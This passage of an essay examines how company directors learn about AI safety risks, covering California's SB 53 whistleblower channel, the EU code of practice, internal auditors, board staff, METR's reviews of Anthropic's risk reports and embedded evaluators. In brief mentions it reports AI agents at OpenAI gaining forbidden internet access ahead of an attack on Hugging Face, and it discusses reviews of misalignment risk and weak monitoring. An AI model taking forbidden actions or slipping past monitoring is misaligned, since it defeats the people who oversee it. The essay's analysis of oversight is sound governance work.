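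Some of the directors could ask useful questions. Nosek was on DeepMind's board before Google bought the company. Harrison has spent years at Google, although SpaceX's lawyers might want to keep a competitor's executive away from detailed test results. Texas law lets directors examine company records for a purpose reasonably related to their role, so either man could ask for the full test results. An engineer worried about Grok could also write directly to a director, but directors stay on the board only as long as Musk allows.

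## Safety reports that reach directors by other routes

A SpaceX engineer who worried about Grok could write to a director, but she would have to pick a sympathetic one and hope that Musk did not find out. California law now gives some employees of AI developers a safer way to get a warning to the board. Directors can also learn about safety from internal auditors, their own staff and outside reviewers. The chief executive does not write these reports, but they may still pass through people who work for him before they reach the directors.

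### California's anonymous channel

California's SB 53, a law on the safety of the most advanced AI models, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its strictest rules apply to "large frontier developers", meaning companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. The definition does not depend on where a company is incorporated, so SpaceX's move to Texas does not exempt it.

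Each of these companies must let employees report anonymously that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public because of a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is, broadly, a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The employee needs only a good-faith belief that the danger exists. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation.

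The reports and the company's responses "shall be shared with officers and directors" at least once a quarter. Greenberg Traurig (2025), a law firm, describes this as a duty to share summaries, but the statute refers to "the disclosures and responses" themselves. A summary could reduce an engineer's detailed complaint about a test to one line in a table, so directors would do well to ask for the full text.

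Under SB 53, if an employee accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company does not have to share the report with that person. The other directors can therefore read a complaint about the chief executive before he does. But the exception does not forbid anyone from telling him, and the law lets the company decide who receives and investigates complaints. If the general counsel handles them and reports to the chief executive, a complaint about the chief executive will go first to someone whose career he controls. A board could avoid this by having such complaints go straight to an independent director.

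According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, only employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents can use the channel to report catastrophic risks, though all employees can most likely use it to report violations of the law. Amendments removed contractors from SB 53's whistleblower protections, according to a California State Assembly analysis, so an outside tester whom a company hires for a few months may not be covered.

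SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, so the right to report violations covers failures to follow the framework. An employee who thinks her colleagues skipped a test that the developer committed to there can report a violation without having to show that the model is dangerous.

Two OpenAI employees reportedly warned top executives by email about weak monitoring, months before the Hugging Face break-in. A qualifying report through the SB 53 channel should have reached the directors within about three months, but an email to an executive does not start that process. Even three months can be too long, since the attack on Hugging Face came only about six weeks after the first signs of forbidden internet access that OpenAI's staff noticed.

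SB 53 also bars a company from punishing a covered employee for reporting such a danger or violation to the attorney general, a federal authority or a person with authority over her. If she shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. The law does not list directors among the protected recipients, but a court might well accept that a director has authority over every employee.

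The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. The maximum was $10 million before the amendments. These penalties cover failures to publish safety documents, report incidents or follow the framework. California's Labor Code covers the internal channel separately, so enforcing it depends largely on employees who are willing to sue. From 1 January 2027, the attorney general must publish an annual summary of whistleblower reports.

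SB 53 also requires developers to give a state agency confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in models they use internally, but it does not require developers to give them to their directors. State officials could therefore learn about a danger in an unreleased model before the board does, unless the board has asked for copies.

### The EU code's chain of responsibility

The European Union has focused on who inside a company is responsible for safety. Its AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce their "systemic risks" (roughly, large-scale harms), report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which the European Commission describes as voluntary.

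The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) calls for companies to divide responsibility for these risks among five levels. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, explains that the first is the "management body in its supervisory function" or another independent body, and the second is the management body in its executive function. In an American company, these correspond roughly to the board and the senior executives. The other levels are the teams that do the work and, if the company has them, its internal and external auditors.

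A company is presumed to meet this part of the code if it assigns oversight to a particular board committee or an independent body and has the risks monitored by an executive who does not also run research or product development. Someone else, such as the head of internal audit, must also check whether the company's risk management works and report to the body responsible for oversight.

That last step gives directors a source of information besides the executives who want to release a model. But the code lets a company adapt these arrangements to its own structure and risks. It gives directors no right to see any particular test result and sets no deadline for telling them about a bad one. The company must send detailed safety reports on its models to the EU's AI Office, but its own staff write them.

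OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code in 2025, and Meta refused, citing legal uncertainty. xAI, which SpaceX later bought, signed only the safety and security chapter. Outsiders cannot tell which body now oversees Grok's risks under the code. It could be a separate body at xAI, but Musk controls xAI through SpaceX.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that companies that sign will have less paperwork and more legal certainty than those that prove compliance in other ways. Meta still has to meet the AI Act's obligations. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models and order a company to withdraw a model from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, far more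 than a single penalty in California.

The fines are for breaching the AI Act, so a signatory would not automatically be fined for having no safety committee on its board, but it would find it harder to show that it was managing its risks. That gives executives a commercial reason to set up the kind of reporting that Delaware's oversight duty also requires.

### Internal auditors

Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, argued for safety auditors in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2024). Internal auditors are employees who check whether a company's risk management works. Unlike most employees, they report to the board, usually through its audit committee.

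Schuett uses a standard model with three "lines". At an AI developer, the first line would be the researchers and product teams whose work creates the risks. The second would be specialists who help those teams manage the risks and challenge their decisions. The third line, internal audit, checks the other two. It should not run the safety tests itself, because it would then be checking its own work.

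An auditor could compare the results of a cyberattack test with what the directors read, and find out who had changed the wording in between. She could also check whether the testers had the time and tools that the company's policy promised. She would not have to decide whether a model was too dangerous to release. Schuett suggests that internal audit could also receive whistleblowers' complaints. At a company covered by SB 53, this would keep the anonymous channel away from managers whom employees might accuse.

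Schuett acknowledges that internal audit adds friction, that senior managers can capture it, and that its value depends on whether the auditors can recognise bad practice. The last problem is especially serious in AI. An accountant can check whether staff followed a testing procedure, but only someone who understands the models can judge whether the procedure was adequate. Few people have that expertise, and the teams they would audit also want to hire them.

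It is easier to guard against executives capturing the head of audit. The audit committee can hire her, set her pay and budget, and require its consent before anyone dismisses her. She should also meet the committee without executives present. If the chief executive sets her bonus, she may not report problems to the board even if she can reach it directly.

The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have an internal audit function, but Nasdaq, whose rules apply to Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX, does not. Many large companies have internal auditors check their accounts and legal compliance anyway, but there is no public sign that any leading AI developer has asked its auditors to examine tests for dangerous capabilities and report the results to directors.

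### A staff for the directors

An internal auditor investigates whether the company's systems work, but a director may just need help understanding a report before tomorrow's vote. In *"Captured Boards"* (2017), the corporate law scholars Kobi Kastiel and Yaron Nili called directors' dependence on management for facts "informational capture". Directors nominated by activist investment funds have an advantage, because the funds' analysts can study the company for them. Kastiel and Nili suggested giving other independent directors similar support through their own staff, which they called a "board suite".

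At an AI developer, two or three specialists could use the time between board meetings to read a model's full evaluation, call the engineers who ran it, and give the directors a page of questions. They could also notice when a quarterly report omitted a measure that the previous one included, which a director with a few hours to read several hundred pages would probably miss.

Cost is a weak objection, because five specialists at $1 million a year each would cost $5 million, a tiny fraction of what a leading developer spends on computing power. The effect on relationships is a more serious objection. Managers may treat the directors' staff as spies and become more careful about what they write down. Directors may also come to depend on their staff's account as heavily as they once depended on the chief executive's. A young analyst who hopes for a job at the company will hesitate to embarrass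 the people who could hire her.

No leading AI developer has announced a permanent staff of this kind for its independent directors. OpenAI's nonprofit comes closest on paper because it can use the company's employees, but an engineer it borrows for a month will presumably go back to the same managers.

### What METR found in Anthropic's risk reports

Outside reviewers do not depend on the company for promotion, and they may have skills that an audit department lacks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports using nonpublic material. Its findings show what a director could miss by reading only the company's report.

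In May 2026, METR published its review of the part of Anthropic's February report that dealt with AI doing research and development by itself (METR 2026). METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from this was very low, but it thought Anthropic's evidence did not establish that. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the original report, but other evidence, including its own tests of the model, persuaded it.

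Anthropic based part of its argument on a survey of its staff. METR objected that the survey was small and badly framed, and that Anthropic's summary had counted a missing answer as a negative one. Directors could not have found that mistake by reading the summary, but an internal auditor or a member of the directors' own staff could have found it in the original answers.

The next risk report came out in August. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined whether models might cause catastrophic harm by acting against their developers' intentions. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk had been low in July, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do that much damage. They called the report "far from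 adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that appeared only in the internal version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have supposed.

A director should care about that reasoning as well as the conclusion. If the risk is low because the safeguards are strong, the board can ask management to maintain them. If it is low because the models are limited, the risk will rise as the company improves them, even if nobody makes a mistake.

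Anthropic gave METR much more access for a later review. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the access between 12 August and 29 October included unreleased models' benchmark scores, internal metrics from training, and interviews with researchers. METR did not try the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests.

This access revealed a difference between the public and private versions of the August report. The public version stated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks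 from the July models were low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Most of the METR team concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but they would not have been surprised if the rate were 1.3 times or three times the old one. With evidence this uncertain, an executive can honestly report that the company is below a threshold when an outsider would say it may be above it, so the board needs to hear from both.

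Anthropic's directors normally receive its internal risk reports, so they were probably better informed than the public about this disagreement. METR's work was valuable to them as a second interpretation by people who had not helped write the report. The public also got this interpretation, but according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster.

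Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the material was commercially sensitive, but conceded that they made METR's work harder to check. He is both the Responsible Scaling Officer, who helps approve Anthropic's risk assessments, and one of the company's seven controlling founders, so the directors cannot treat his judgement as a check on the founders.

Directors can read METR's published conclusions without management passing them on, but they can see the redacted evidence only if the company gives it to them. If the company had a copy of the full review, a director would have a strong claim to see it, since she could hardly judge METR's warning without the evidence. Publication also makes it difficult for directors to say they never saw the warning, which could matter if shareholders later accused them of ignoring a danger.

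### Evaluators inside the company

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training methods and its finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

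The following month, Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company can require redactions of certain sensitive findings but cannot veto publication. For the October review, METR had accepted terms that let Anthropic veto the whole document, but the company did not use the veto.

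Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names two other evaluators, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. OpenAI has also let outside groups assess its models on its premises. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) made embedded evaluators one of five principles for a law that would bind the whole industry.

Evaluators who work beside the engineers could learn about tests that directors do not know to ask about. At OpenAI, the staff who rebuilt the crashed server in July did not know what another team had seen agents doing in May. An evaluator who could read both teams' messages might have made the connection.

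Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that such evaluators can stay independent. Bank supervisors have power because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines. Without similar legal backing, Karpf expects evaluators to resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose the fraud at its client Enron. He also thinks pay threatens their independence. If evaluators earn a fifth as much as the engineers at the next desk, they will eventually apply for the engineers' jobs, and if the company's investors pay them as much as the engineers, they will depend on those investors.

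Anthropic's criteria address part of this. Its evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and not depend on it financially or operationally. They could still hope to work there. A ban on joining the company for a year or two after an evaluation would help, though it would also make evaluators harder to recruit. Amodei's November proposal goes further towards answering Karpf, because a company could not withdraw access that the law required. Until such a law passes, Anthropic's commitment is voluntary.

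*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that talk of auditing AI companies is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. An AI evaluator often has to offer a judgement where a financial auditor could apply accounting standards. Boards therefore have reason to ask for the evaluators' evidence and disagreements rather than a simple pass or fail.

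Amodei's short definition of the role includes reporting incidents but does not specify who should receive the reports. If the reports go first to the safety team or the chief executive, the directors will hear about an incident when management decides to tell them, or when METR publishes. Publication could take weeks, and the most important details might be redacted. The evaluators' contract could instead entitle them to call the chair of the board's safety committee at any time and to show the committee everything they have seen. It could also bar management from ending their access without the committee's consent. A majority of the board could insist on these terms without waiting for a new law.
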